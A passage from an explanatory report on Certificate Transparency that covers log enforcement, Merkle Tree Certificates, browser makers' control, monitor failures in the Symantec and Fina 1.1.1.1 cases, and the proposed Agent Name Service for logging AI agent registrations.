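| Other Android apps | Android has built-in support from version 16; Google advises apps not to check on earlier versions |
| Server programs and command-line tools | Usually not |

The last row matters for AI agents because they often call tool endpoints through ordinary server software. A false certificate for an endpoint could therefore deceive an agent even though Chrome would reject it.

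Checking SCTs takes continuous maintenance, which helps explain the gaps. Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period, so new logs continually replace old ones. A program with an outdated list of logs would reject good certificates whose SCTs came from newer logs. To avoid this, Chrome stops checking when its list is more than 70 days old.

Some app developers added Certificate Transparency checks using third-party libraries that downloaded Chrome's list of logs without Google's permission. According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists*, several updates to the list caused severe failures in those apps. Google has stopped adding real logs to the copies that these libraries receive, and it tells developers to remove the libraries.

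Google is also breaking the affected apps on purpose, because it has no other way to reach some of their developers. Between 1 July and 1 November 2026, it planned to cut off the real logs for up to four hours at a time, at most once every two weeks.

For apps that their developers cannot update in time, Google offers two "mimic" logs. These logs record no certificates, and Google has published their private keys so that anyone can use them to sign SCTs. An app that accepts these SCTs will keep working, but it will also accept a false certificate that nobody has logged. Google says such apps get none of CT's security benefits.

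### Certificates that exist only in a log

Engineers are developing the *Merkle Tree Certificate* (MTC), which a CA cannot issue without logging it. An inclusion proof replaces the CA's signature on each certificate. The main motive is to prepare for quantum computers, which may one day be able to forge the signatures that websites use today. Signatures that could resist such an attack are much larger. A typical secure connection begins with an exchange containing five signatures and two public keys. Switching all of them to a post-quantum method would take the exchange above 10 kilobytes, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale*.

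An MTC avoids most of that cost by using the tree from the previous section:

1. The CA checks that the shop controls its domain and adds an entry for the shop to a Merkle tree.
2. The CA signs one tree head that covers a whole batch of new certificates.
3. Browsers receive selected tree heads, called landmarks, in the background.
4. When a customer connects, the shop's server sends its public key, one signature of its own and an inclusion proof.
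5. The browser calculates the top hash from the proof and compares it with the landmark it already holds.

For a tree of a million certificates, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A browser whose landmarks are out of date can use a larger, standalone form of the certificate.

Today a program can verify a CA's signature, ignore the SCTs and still connect. With an MTC, the program has to check the inclusion proof to tell whether the certificate is genuine, so it cannot skip the check for logging. MTCs also remove the gap between promising to add a certificate to a log and adding it. That gap caused many of the log failures Ayer counted.

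Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says that this design makes it "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree". But the tree is not necessarily public, because a dishonest CA could still create a split view by signing a second tree and showing it only to its victims. Google's plan mentions "mirroring cosigners", outside parties that keep copies of a CA's tree and countersign its tree heads. They would do much the same job as witnesses, and the protection against a hidden tree will depend on how many of their signatures browsers require.

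The timetables are close together:

- **Google** is already testing MTCs on real connections with Cloudflare, and an ordinary certificate backs up every MTC in the test. In the first quarter of 2027 it plans to invite some log operators to help start public issuance. In the third quarter it plans to open a new root store, which will accept only MTCs, to other CAs.
- **Let's Encrypt** is aiming for a staging system that issues MTCs in late 2026 and one ready for production in 2027, as Let's Encrypt announced in June 2026.
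- **Cloudflare** said on 29 September 2026 that it would become a public CA. It plans to issue production MTCs from the first quarter of 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026).

The standard is unfinished, so some of these dates may slip. Ordinary certificates will also remain in use alongside MTCs for years. As long as a browser accepts both kinds for a site, an attacker can use a false certificate of the older kind. To protect against this, Google intends to let sites opt in to having browsers accept only quantum-resistant certificates for them.

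### The power of a few browser makers

Google, Apple and Mozilla made certificate logging compulsory through decisions about their own software, without legislation. Google has taken the leading role. It decides at its own discretion which CAs Chrome trusts. It also decides which logs count, and its policy for log operators provides for testing logs before they are added to Chrome and monitoring them afterwards. Google also runs a CA and several logs, so it sets rules for its competitors.

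According to *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025), Firefox recognizes the logs on Chrome's list, and log operators should apply through Google's program. Mozilla keeps the right to reject a log but has no separate admission process. For several years Google also required every certificate to have an SCT from a Google log. It dropped that requirement in April 2022, after Chrome had begun to audit samples of SCTs from all logs (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

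CAs know that they depend on browser vendors. When Google announced its plans for MTCs, DigiCert (2026) told its customers that the announcement "puts everyone on notice". Even Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, has had to apply to the Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla root programs. All four applications were pending at the end of September 2026, and Cloudflare will not issue ordinary certificates until the process is complete.

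Google's power to act alone has some limits. CAs and browser makers jointly agree on the basic rules for issuing certificates through the CA/Browser Forum, and Google cannot grant exceptions. Apple sets the rules on its own devices, and Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive* records that those rules prevented Chrome from using its own root store on iPhones. CAs can also change Google's mind, though only if Google is willing to listen. Google once proposed to drop any root certificate after seven years, and its *Moving Forward, Together* describes how Google extended the limit to fifteen after hearing from CAs and studying data on how widely software recognized their certificates.

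The best defence of having a few dominant browsers is that logging would probably have remained voluntary without them. Suppose fifty browsers had 2% of users each, and one began to reject unlogged certificates. Its users would see warnings on sites that loaded normally everywhere else. Many would blame the browser and switch, and the CAs would have little reason to change. When the most widely used browser rejects a certificate, the site loses a large part of its visitors, and its owner has to press the CA to fix the problem. The order of events fits this explanation, since Chrome moved first and Firefox, with far fewer users, waited until nearly everyone complied.

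This argument justifies a browser maker's power to refuse unlogged certificates, but it is a weaker justification for Google's control over the list of logs. Apple maintains a separate list, which suggests that Firefox relies on Google's for convenience. A shared body could test and admit logs while each browser maker still decided whether to enforce its decisions. Anyone who wanted compulsory logging for AI agents would also have to settle who could refuse an unlogged agent and who would choose the logs.

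MTCs could increase Google's influence, at least at the start. Google will invite only organizations that had a usable log in Chrome before 1 February 2026 to the first public phase, and other CAs will have to wait for the new root store's requirements. Google argues that these operators have already shown they can run reliable public services. It wants later applicants to prove themselves first by copying and countersigning other CAs' trees, and continuous public monitoring to do the job of annual audits. Outsiders could then check more of the evidence for admitting or removing a CA, but Google would still make the decision for Chrome.

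## What monitors have found and missed

A false certificate in a public log remains dangerous until someone sees it and gets browsers to reject it. For the shop in the earlier example, a monitor's work has five steps:

1. Fetch every new entry from the logs that browsers recognize.
2. Pick out the certificates that name the shop's domain or any address under it.
3. Decide which of those certificates the shop did not order.
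4. Alert someone who can deal with them.
5. Get the CA to revoke them, or the browser makers to block them.

Software can do the first two steps alone, but the third requires facts that only the shop has. The shop can turn some of them into a fixed policy. For example, if it gets its certificates only from Let's Encrypt, the software can flag one from any other CA. That policy would miss a false certificate from Let's Encrypt, so a more careful shop would also give the monitor a list of the public keys its servers use. A large company whose departments order certificates separately may have no such list, and then someone has to read the alerts and ask the departments about them. The fifth step depends on the CA and the browser makers, because a monitor cannot revoke or block anything.

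Anyone can spot certain errors without private knowledge, such as a certificate for an unregistered domain. In one week of December 2025, a monitor operator found 16 CAs issuing certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. The CAs had mishandled a routine change of logs, according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). But an impostor's certificate for a real bank may contain no such error.

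A false certificate is *recorded* when a log contains it. It is *noticed* when someone who can tell it is false sees it. It is *acted on* when the CA revokes it, or when a browser maker blocks it or penalizes the CA. Merkle trees and browser rules help ensure that certificates are recorded, but people still have to notice the false ones and act on them.

### Symantec

On 14 September 2015, Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, issued an extended-validation precertificate for google.com and www.google.com under its Thawte brand. Google had not requested it. Google's *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reports that Google found the precertificate through the logs, which already covered extended-validation certificates, and blocked its key in Chrome. Through discussions with Symantec, Google traced the precertificate to an internal Symantec test.

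Within four weeks, one precertificate had led to the disclosure of more than 2,600 test certificates. Symantec first reported 23, covering Google, Opera and three other organizations, that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's staff found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Google sent its findings to the other root programs on 6 October. After another audit, Symantec announced on 12 October that it had found 164 more certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

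Symantec had its own records and had already investigated, but outsiders with a partial public list found certificates it had missed. Google responded with the special logging rule for Symantec described earlier, which took effect on 1 June 2016. It also asked Symantec to explain why it had missed the extra certificates and to undergo an outside security audit. Sleevi argued that wider logging would have given much more insight into the problem and might have revealed it sooner.

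The case reopened in January 2017, when a post on a forum for security professionals drew attention to more questionable Symantec certificates, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. Google's main complaint was now about supervision. gHacks' *Google: timeline for distrusting all Symantec Certificates in Chrome* quotes Google as saying that Symantec had let several organizations issue certificates without the necessary oversight. Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017) reports that Google alleged 30,000 improper certificates, while Symantec admitted only 127 suspicious ones. The two companies may have been counting different things, since a CA can fail to supervise the checks behind a certificate whose information turns out to be accurate.

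After what Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) calls significant debate, the Chrome team and others in the industry agreed at the end of July 2017 to remove trust in Symantec's infrastructure. Chrome did this in stages:

- **Chrome 65** stopped accepting certificates that the old infrastructure issued after 1 December 2017.
- **Chrome 66** stopped accepting those issued before 1 June 2016.
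- **Chrome 70** was the release in which Google planned to reject all the rest.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains that certificates issued before June 2016 were the most at risk, given the problems that browser makers and others had found. Symantec's compulsory logging began at that same cutoff, so the certificates that Chrome accepted for longest were the ones outsiders could best inspect.

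Symantec had about 30% of the market, according to Terms.Law, which is one reason removing trust in its certificates needed a long transition. In April 2018, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* was still warning site operators that their sites would break unless they replaced their certificates. By then Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a 30% stake.

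More than two and a half years passed between the first finding and the release of Chrome 66. Google was also unusually well placed to respond, because it owned the domain on the certificate, read the logs and made a browser that could penalize Symantec. The owners of the 76 other domains could have found their certificates in a complete log, but would have needed a browser maker's help to penalize Symantec.

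### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the IP address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. A device cannot look up the service's own name before connecting to it, so it connects directly to the address. For encrypted connections, the service's certificate therefore has to contain that address.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates that included 1.1.1.1, without Cloudflare's permission. All of them were in public logs. According to dates Cloudflare published, Fina revoked five within 33 minutes of issuing them. The other seven stayed unrevoked for 9 to 102 days. Fina revoked three of those within five minutes of one another on 6 November 2024, so someone there may have been cleaning up after tests. It issued the next of the twelve in March 2025.

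Even an outsider could see that the certificates looked odd, because one named its owner as "TEST D.D." and they also listed domains such as test11.hr, most of which nobody had registered. Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its systems internally and that the IP addresses had been entered incorrectly. Cloudflare replied that Fina should have used an address of its own, and that publishing test certificates in the logs was not a mistake.

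The first public mention of the certificates came on 1 September 2025, on the discussion site Hacker News, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first one. Someone reported them through Cloudflare's vulnerability disclosure program the next day, and a second report followed early on 3 September. Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports and began to investigate only after seeing a message on a public mailing list later that morning, about 30 hours after the first direct report.

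After its staff understood the problem, Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 UTC and notified Fina, Microsoft and the EU authority eight minutes later. Microsoft, whose root store included Fina, said that evening that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last of them the following morning.

Cloudflare offers certificate monitoring to its customers, so it might have been expected to find the certificates itself. It gives three reasons why it did not:

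- Its monitoring software failed to send alerts for certificates that contained IP addresses.
- Its filters were too weak. Cloudflare manages so many names that its staff could not keep up with reviewing the alerts by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

The first failure was a software fault, but the other two occurred when someone had to tell wrong certificates from ordinary ones. Cloudflare would have had to record which certificates it expected in a form its software could use. Sending more alerts to the same staff might have made things worse.

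Cloudflare also calls the detection "a lucky one". Most programs that look up domain names do not require proof of logging, so those that trusted Fina would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them. Fina had no general duty to log them either. *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* (Ristić, 2026) points out that the CA/Browser Forum's basic rules for issuing certificates do not require logging. Chrome's rule of June 2026 would not have applied to Fina, which was not in Chrome's root store. Cloudflare wants every root program that includes Fina to require logging.

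Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and control of the connection between the victim and 1.1.1.1. Fina said the keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare also acknowledged that it would probably not have seen an attacker intercepting a victim's traffic.

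Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September that three of Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were still valid. By the next day, readers had found faults in Fina's other certificates. One was for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others had spaces in their domain names or listed addresses that work only inside a private network. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina unit involved. Someone could have read them all in a few hours, but nobody seems to have had a reason to.

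Unmitigated Risk asked whether Cloudflare had a proper route from alert to action. The same question applies to whoever receives a complaint. Ben Wilson of Mozilla wrote on the mailing list that an incident report from Fina would be very useful, but that Fina had never been in Mozilla's root program. Mozilla therefore had no membership to withdraw if Fina refused. Fina took about 18 hours from Cloudflare's first notice to revoke the remaining certificates. In February 2026, Chrome's root program wrote to another CA, certSIGN, about the timing of the SCTs in a single certificate. According to *certSIGN*, an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, the CA acknowledged the message and began investigating 21 minutes later. Two cases prove little, but a CA has good reason to answer quickly when the sender can remove it from a browser.

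### Certificates that a search does not return

Few domain owners read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that a monitor covering all the working public logs in the second half of 2018 had to download about 7.8 million new entries, or 44 gigabytes, every day. The smallest set of logs that would cover Chrome's rules at the time still produced 28 gigabytes a day. By 2022 the total was about 15 million entries a day. Most owners therefore rely on a monitoring service. Dahlberg and Pulls point out in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) that this makes the service a trusted third party, although CT was meant to reduce the need for trust.

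Li and colleagues tested how far that trust was justified. They asked five services for all the unexpired certificates of 6,000 websites, including the 1,000 most popular. Nobody had a complete list for comparison, so they combined the five sets of results and counted the certificates each service had left out. The true gaps could be larger, because a certificate that all five missed would not appear in the combined list.

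Sun, Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with six services in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024). They searched for about 4,000 domains over 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates. The table shows the share of certificates that each service failed to return, with the 2020 percentages calculated from the study's counts.

| Service | 1,000 most popular sites, 2018 | Sites ranked 500,001 to 1,000,000, 2019 | Missing at least once, 2020 | Missing throughout, 2020 |
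|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Entrust | not tested | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The gaps were much smaller for small sites than in the headline figures. The less popular sites had fewer than nine certificates each on average, and three of the five services returned over 99% of them. The largest gaps involved companies with hundreds or thousands of certificates, and these companies are also attractive targets.

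Ayer, whose company SSLMate runs Cert Spotter, disputes the results of Li and colleagues. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list about this research, Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of his service's longer answers and had counted as missing some certificates from CAs that browsers do not trust. He also said they could not show him any certificate that met browsers' logging rules and was missing from Cert Spotter. He has a commercial interest, but the later study partly supports him. It found no certificate that SSLMate missed throughout, and 79% of those it missed at least once were missing because a search had failed with an error message, so users would at least know to try again.

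In another test, whose results his objections do not explain, Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew exactly what a search should return. Four services returned all 102 within eight hours of the certificates appearing in the logs. Facebook's service was still missing 21 of them about four weeks after they were issued.

In 2020, crt.sh missed certificates only because of delays. Sun and colleagues estimated that nearly all new certificates appeared within 2 days at Google and SSLMate, 6 days at crt.sh and 15 days at Censys. Entrust took 34 days, longer than the 25 days between the creation of DigiNotar's false Google certificate and the start of the mass attack in Iran.

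Attackers could have exploited some of the other faults. Domain names are not case-sensitive, but Entrust's search was, and it missed all 1,428 certificates with mixed-case names. An attacker who obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could therefore have hidden it from anyone who searched for the name in lowercase. Facebook's service lost certificates when search results ran to several pages. After Sun and colleagues reported this, Facebook fixed the fault but limited each search to the 10,000 oldest certificates, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired ones.

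Both studies are several years old, and the services have probably fixed many of these faults. The studies also tested searches rather than subscriber alerts, so they do not show how often an alert fails to arrive. *SoK* (2023), a survey of systems built on public logs, still lists the underlying problem that monitors cannot guarantee a complete set of certificates, so they may miss a fraudulent one that has been logged.

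### Who checks the monitors

About a dozen services probably do most of the monitoring for other people. Sun and colleagues list twelve, ten running and two suspended, but do not say how many domains each covers. The work may be concentrated in fewer services than that. Cloudflare has its own monitor, yet its staff relied on crt.sh, which the CA Sectigo maintains, to investigate the certificates for 1.1.1.1. New services still appear. In June 2026, Meller asked to have one, CertObserver, added to the CT community's list (*Add CertObserver to the list of monitors*, 2026).

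Sun and colleagues propose *watchers*, programs that send the same search to several monitors and compare the answers. Their program took less than three minutes on average to check one domain with all six services and downloaded about 1.2 megabytes, so a bank could easily do this for its main domains. In the discussion that Kimura started, Matt Palmer preferred a contract in which the monitor guarantees complete results. He wrote that an owner who uses a service without such a guarantee has no legitimate reason to complain.

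Other proposals would let customers check a monitor's work with cryptography. Dahlberg and Pulls designed an extension to CT that lets a domain owner verify that a monitoring service's notifications are correct. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a domain owner who finds a false certificate in use even though the monitor it hired raised no alarm. The paper models a version of CT with receipts that can be used to test whether the CA, the monitor or both are to blame. Comparing several services might have revealed that Cloudflare's software was ignoring IP addresses, but Cloudflare's staff would still have lacked time to read the alerts they already had.

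## A log of agent registrations

The nearest equivalent of a certificate for an AI agent is an *agent registration*, an entry that binds the agent's name and declared version to an accountable operator or domain. Proposals for agent identifiers differ on what the identifiers should reveal.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, considers identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity records as ways for outsiders to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each running instance of a system, such as one chat session. A user could use the identifier to check whether the system has a safety certification. After an incident, an investigator could use it to find out whom to investigate, and anyone could use it to find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

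If a furniture maker's purchasing agent ordered four thousand litres of varnish, the supplier could use an identifier for each run of the agent to find out which run had placed the order and who could stop it. The Agent Name Service (ANS), a registry that the domain-name company GoDaddy already runs, instead registers one version of an agent at one domain name. Thousands of copies of that version may run at once, and the registration does not distinguish between them.

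GoDaddy argues for a shared registry on the grounds that agents cannot all make separate arrangements with each other. It calculates that 1,000 agents would form about 500,000 pairs, each of which might need its own exchange of credentials. This somewhat overstates the problem, since the furniture maker's agent deals with only a few dozen suppliers. But a supplier with thousands of customers would benefit from a single way to check who is calling.

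### Registering the purchasing agent

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed a directory that would let agents find each other securely. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues redesigned it around a Merkle-tree log in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (2026). They submitted their draft to the IETF in April 2026, but the IETF has not endorsed it, and it expired on 15 October. The specification now consists of seven documents, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026), so some details of the April design may have changed.

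Suppose the furniture maker puts its agent at `buyer.furniture.example` and calls the current version 1.4.0. The agent's ANS name is then `ans://v1.4.0.buyer.furniture.example`. Under the April draft, registration has five steps:

1. The furniture maker applies to a *registration authority* (the registry). It supplies the domain name, the version, a public key for the agent and at least one endpoint where others can reach the agent.
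2. The registry checks that the furniture maker controls the domain. The furniture maker has to publish a particular value in the domain's records or on its web server, which is the automated test that many CAs use for websites.
3. The registry obtains two certificates. A public CA issues an ordinary *server certificate* for the domain, unless the furniture maker already has one. A private CA issues an *identity certificate* for the full ANS name, including the version.
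4. The registry signs a record of the registration and sends it to the log. The log's software adds the record to a Merkle tree and signs a new tree head. After this step nobody can withdraw the entry.
5. The registry returns the certificates and the text of several records for the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. The furniture maker publishes them. One tells callers how to reach the agent, one contains the server certificate's hash, and one points to the log entry.

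The agent needs two certificates because industry rules forbid public CAs from putting this kind of name in a server certificate. The server certificate goes into the CT logs like any other. The identity certificate comes from a private CA that browsers do not trust, so their logging rules do not cover it. The ANS log provides the public record of identity certificates. Anyone who wants to check one must first install the private CA's root certificate.

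ANS avoids a weakness of CT because callers never have to accept a promise to add an entry later. An entry becomes visible only after the log operator has signed a tree head that covers it, and the draft's target for this is a median delay of half a second.

The draft is less clear about the DNS records. In its sequence of steps, the log entry comes before the records are published, but in its list of registration states, the registry verifies the records before the agent becomes active. If the sequence is right, the log could contain an entry for an agent whose DNS records were never published.

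### SCITT and signed statements

The ANS log follows an architecture from SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF working group. SCITT extends the idea of a transparency log from certificates to signed statements about any product in a supply chain. A company signs a statement, and a log operator registers it and returns a *receipt* that anyone can check later. In ANS, the statement is the registry's signed record, and the receipt contains the inclusion proof.

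Courtney and colleagues want ANS receipts to work with other SCITT services. A buyer could then use the same software to check receipts for an agent and for software the agent contains. The draft requires every ANS log to operate as a SCITT service, yet lists formal compliance as a future goal. The project's reference code already issues receipts in a SCITT format, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms. As with an inclusion proof in CT, a valid receipt shows that the operator registered a statement, not that the statement is true.

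### Changes during an agent's life

The furniture maker has to register a new version whenever it changes the agent's code or configuration. The log then gains further entries:

| Event | When it enters the log |
|---|---|
| Registered | The operator registers a new agent or a new version |
| Renewed | A certificate is about to expire and the code has not changed |
| Deprecated | The operator wants users to move to another version |
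| Revoked | The operator retires the agent, or the registry finds that someone else now controls the domain |
| Expired | The registration has run out |

Each new version's entry names the version it replaces, so a reader can trace the order of versions. But the old version stays active until somebody revokes it, and the registry sets no deadline for doing so. If the log lists versions 1.4.0 and 1.5.0 as active, a reader cannot tell which one is placing the orders, or whether either is.

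Version numbers can also mislead a reader about the code. Suppose version 1.0.1 has a bug and the furniture maker wants to return to 1.0.0. Under the draft, the furniture maker registers the old code again as 1.0.2 and revokes 1.0.1. The log then shows three versions of the agent, although 1.0.0 and 1.0.2 have the same code.

If a new operator proves control of a domain that already has an active agent, the registry must revoke the earlier registration. This rule protects customers when a domain changes hands, but an attacker who took over the furniture maker's DNS records for an hour could use it to get the genuine registration revoked. Because revocation is permanent, the furniture maker would have to regain its domain and register again. The log would still show when the change took place.

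### Bronze, Silver and Gold

Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking for software that calls an agent:

- **Bronze:** The caller checks the server certificate in the ordinary way.
- **Silver:** The caller also compares the certificate's hash with the one in the agent's DNS records. These records need their own digital signatures, through a system called DNSSEC.
- **Gold:** The caller also checks the agent's entry in the log.

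The level describes what the caller has done. Two companies that call the same agent may reach different levels, and the agent's operator cannot claim Gold as a rating.

The Silver and Gold levels can stop an attack that CT would only reveal. Suppose an intruder at a CA obtains a false certificate for a timber supplier's domain, as one did for Google's at DigiNotar. A Bronze caller would accept the certificate, but a Silver or Gold caller would find that the hash did not match and could refuse to connect before any money moved. This protection is useful because the server software that agents run on seldom checks for SCTs.

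The draft weakens this protection by letting callers fall back to weaker checks. If the DNS records have no valid signatures, the caller relies on the ordinary certificate check, and the registry only warns operators whose domains lack DNSSEC. If the caller cannot reach the log, it drops to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who controls the caller's network connection may be able to force this downgrade by blocking the log. Chrome refuses to load a page whose certificate lacks the required SCTs.

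An operator can attach a receipt to the agent's description file so that callers can check the log entry offline. But a receipt from March cannot show that the registry revoked the agent in April, so a caller who wants to know the agent's current state still has to contact the log.

No browser maker enforces these checks. Platforms that receive requests from agents have to add the check themselves, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. A supplier whose software performs only the Bronze check will deal with unregistered agents as readily as with registered ones.

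### A monitor that reports but cannot revoke

ANS includes an *integrity monitor*, a service that checks an agent's live DNS records and description file against the log. In the draft's example, an agent's DNS record has changed to point to a description on a malicious site, and the monitor publishes a report with the expected and actual values. The target is to detect such a change within 24 hours, so a customer could still pay a false invoice before the change is detected.

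A monitor cannot revoke a registration or order the registry to do so. Otherwise anyone who ran or broke into a monitor could shut down a competitor's agent. The registry must not act on a report from a single monitor, and every report must include cryptographic evidence, which the registry checks. If enough monitors agree and the evidence is valid, the registry adds a *suppression* event to the log, and directories that follow the log drop the agent from their listings. The registry can reverse a suppression but not a revocation. The draft does not specify how many monitors must agree.

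The integrity monitor does a different job from a CT monitor. It can find a difference between the log and the live service, but if someone fraudulently registers an agent at the furniture maker's domain, the two may match. Only the furniture maker knows that it never ordered the registration, so it would also have to watch the log for its own name. CT's method works well here, because a company that keeps a list of its agents can compare it with the public record. The slow response to the certificates for 1.1.1.1 suggests that many companies would not make that comparison.

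### What an entry proves

Courtney and colleagues claim only that their system proves which version an operator declared and when. A log entry is also evidence for a few other facts, but not for several that a customer might care about.

| Question | What the log entry offers |
|---|---|
| Who controlled the domain? | The registry's signed statement that the operator passed the domain check |
| Which version did the operator declare, and when? | The version number and the time |
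| Which company is behind the domain? | A legal identifier, if the operator chose to supply one |
| Which code is running? | No evidence beyond the operator's version number |
| Which model does the agent use? | No field for it |
| Which tools does the agent call? | No field for them |
| Does the agent behave well? | Nothing; the draft leaves this to auditors and scoring services |

The first answer depends on the registry's honesty, because the log operator does not repeat the domain check. The domain's controller may also be a hosting platform that neither wrote the agent nor uses it.

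The absence of tools from the log matters most for tracing dependencies. A registration lists the endpoints where others can reach the agent and may list the functions it offers, but it does not list the endpoints the agent calls. If the catalogue company and the furniture maker both registered, a reader of the log would see both agents but no record that one depends on the other. An operator may attach a list of software components to the description file, which could include a model. But the attachment is optional, and in the draft's example the operator itself vouches for the list.

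Publicity for ANS has claimed more than the draft does. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it intended to take on ANS as a project. It said people would be able to verify what permissions an agent has and whether its code "remain[s] authentic and unchanged". But the April draft lists proof of the running code as future work, and It's FOSS notes that ANS leaves the receiving system to decide what an agent may do.

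### The look-alike supplier

The draft opens with two cases that ANS is meant to address. In the first, a payment agent is about to send $50,000 to a supplier that bills through its own agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it, so the payment agent cannot tell the impostor from the supplier.

Registration alone does not solve this. The attacker controls the look-alike domain and can therefore pass the domain check, obtain both certificates and get a genuine log entry. A payment agent that ran all the Gold checks would find nothing wrong. A malicious operator with its own domain can meet the minimum requirements, although Zawya's *GoDaddy creates global trusted identity naming system for AI agents* presents ANS as helping to distinguish legitimate agents from malicious ones.

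The payment agent needs some independent knowledge of the supplier. If the purchase contract gives the supplier's domain, the agent can compare it with the one on the invoice, though an ordinary certificate would then expose the impostor too. ANS adds more when the contract gives the supplier's *Legal Entity Identifier*, a standard code for a company, because the agent could look for the same code in the log entry, whatever domain the supplier used. This works only if the registry has confirmed that the applicant is the company with that code. The draft makes the code optional and mentions a separate check of organizations "when applicable", but doesn't describe it.

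The log could still help indirectly. The supplier could search it for names that resemble its own and might find the impostor before the invoice goes out. A payment agent could also hold a large payment to an agent first registered three days earlier. Neither measure is conclusive, since honest companies register new agents too.

### The supplier that changes its model

In the second case, a legitimate supplier passes a security audit and then quietly replaces the model behind its agent. The certificate is still valid and the endpoint still works, but the audit no longer describes the agent customers are using.

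ANS handles this well if the supplier follows the rules. Suppose the auditor examined version 1.5.0. When the supplier changes the model, it registers version 1.6.0, and a customer can see that this version is newer than the audited one.

If the supplier does not register the change, nothing in ANS reveals it. The domain, certificates and DNS records stay the same. If the description file also stays the same, the integrity monitor finds no mismatch and a Gold caller gets the same result as before. The draft requires a new version number for every change, but it relies on the operator to report its own changes.

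The entry for version 1.5.0 may still be useful in a dispute. For example, a customer who learned of the change from a former employee could use the entry to show that the supplier had continued to declare the audited version, and the supplier could not alter it. This may deter a supplier that values its contracts. It would not deter a supplier that is unaware of the change because the AI company replaced the model without changing its name. Detecting that would require proof that the AI company serves the declared model, which an agent registration cannot provide.

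### A thousand registrations an hour

The draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for the registry, or 24,000 a day. If 100,000 agents each registered one change a day, the registry would need to handle more than four times that many.

A Merkle tree can handle a large volume of agent registrations. One of Valsorda's CT logs normally receives about 20 certificates a second, and the ANS draft describes a log expected to hold billions of events. Each new version of an agent takes more work to register than to log, because the registry must recheck the domain and obtain a new identity certificate, and the operator must publish new DNS records. GoDaddy says it allows 30 to 180 seconds for DNS changes to spread, though many registrations can wait at the same time.

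The target rate is probably conservative. GoDaddy's existing certificate service manages more than 100 million active certificates. Even if each lasted a full year, replacing them would take about 270,000 new certificates a day. The draft also allows several registries to run side by side. A few registries at the target rate, or one with a higher limit, could serve 100,000 agents.

The greater difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. The draft requires a new version for a change in "code/config", and an agent's configuration may include written instructions that its operator edits several times a day. Software can reduce registration to a single command, but operators will still be tempted to skip it for small edits, which can greatly change an agent's behaviour. If operators register only the changes they consider important, the log will depend on their judgement. If they register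 everything, customers will have to find the significant changes among many trivial ones, much as Cloudflare's staff had to with their certificate alerts.

### One company for the registry and the log

ANS has no equivalent of Chrome's rule that a certificate's SCTs must come from at least two log operators. GoDaddy built both the ANS registry and the ANS log. It connected them to its own certificate and DNS services, which it says saved about three months of engineering time.

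A small business may also buy its domain name, DNS hosting and server certificate from GoDaddy. All three Gold checks would then depend on one company, although the draft treats them as separate channels of trust. GoDaddy's registry supports other DNS providers, so customers can reduce this dependence by using one.

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that an organization that runs both the registry and the log could, if compromised, forge events with no independent check. It might add a false registration to the public log, where the domain's owner could find it, or keep the registration out of the public log and show it only to the victim (a split view).

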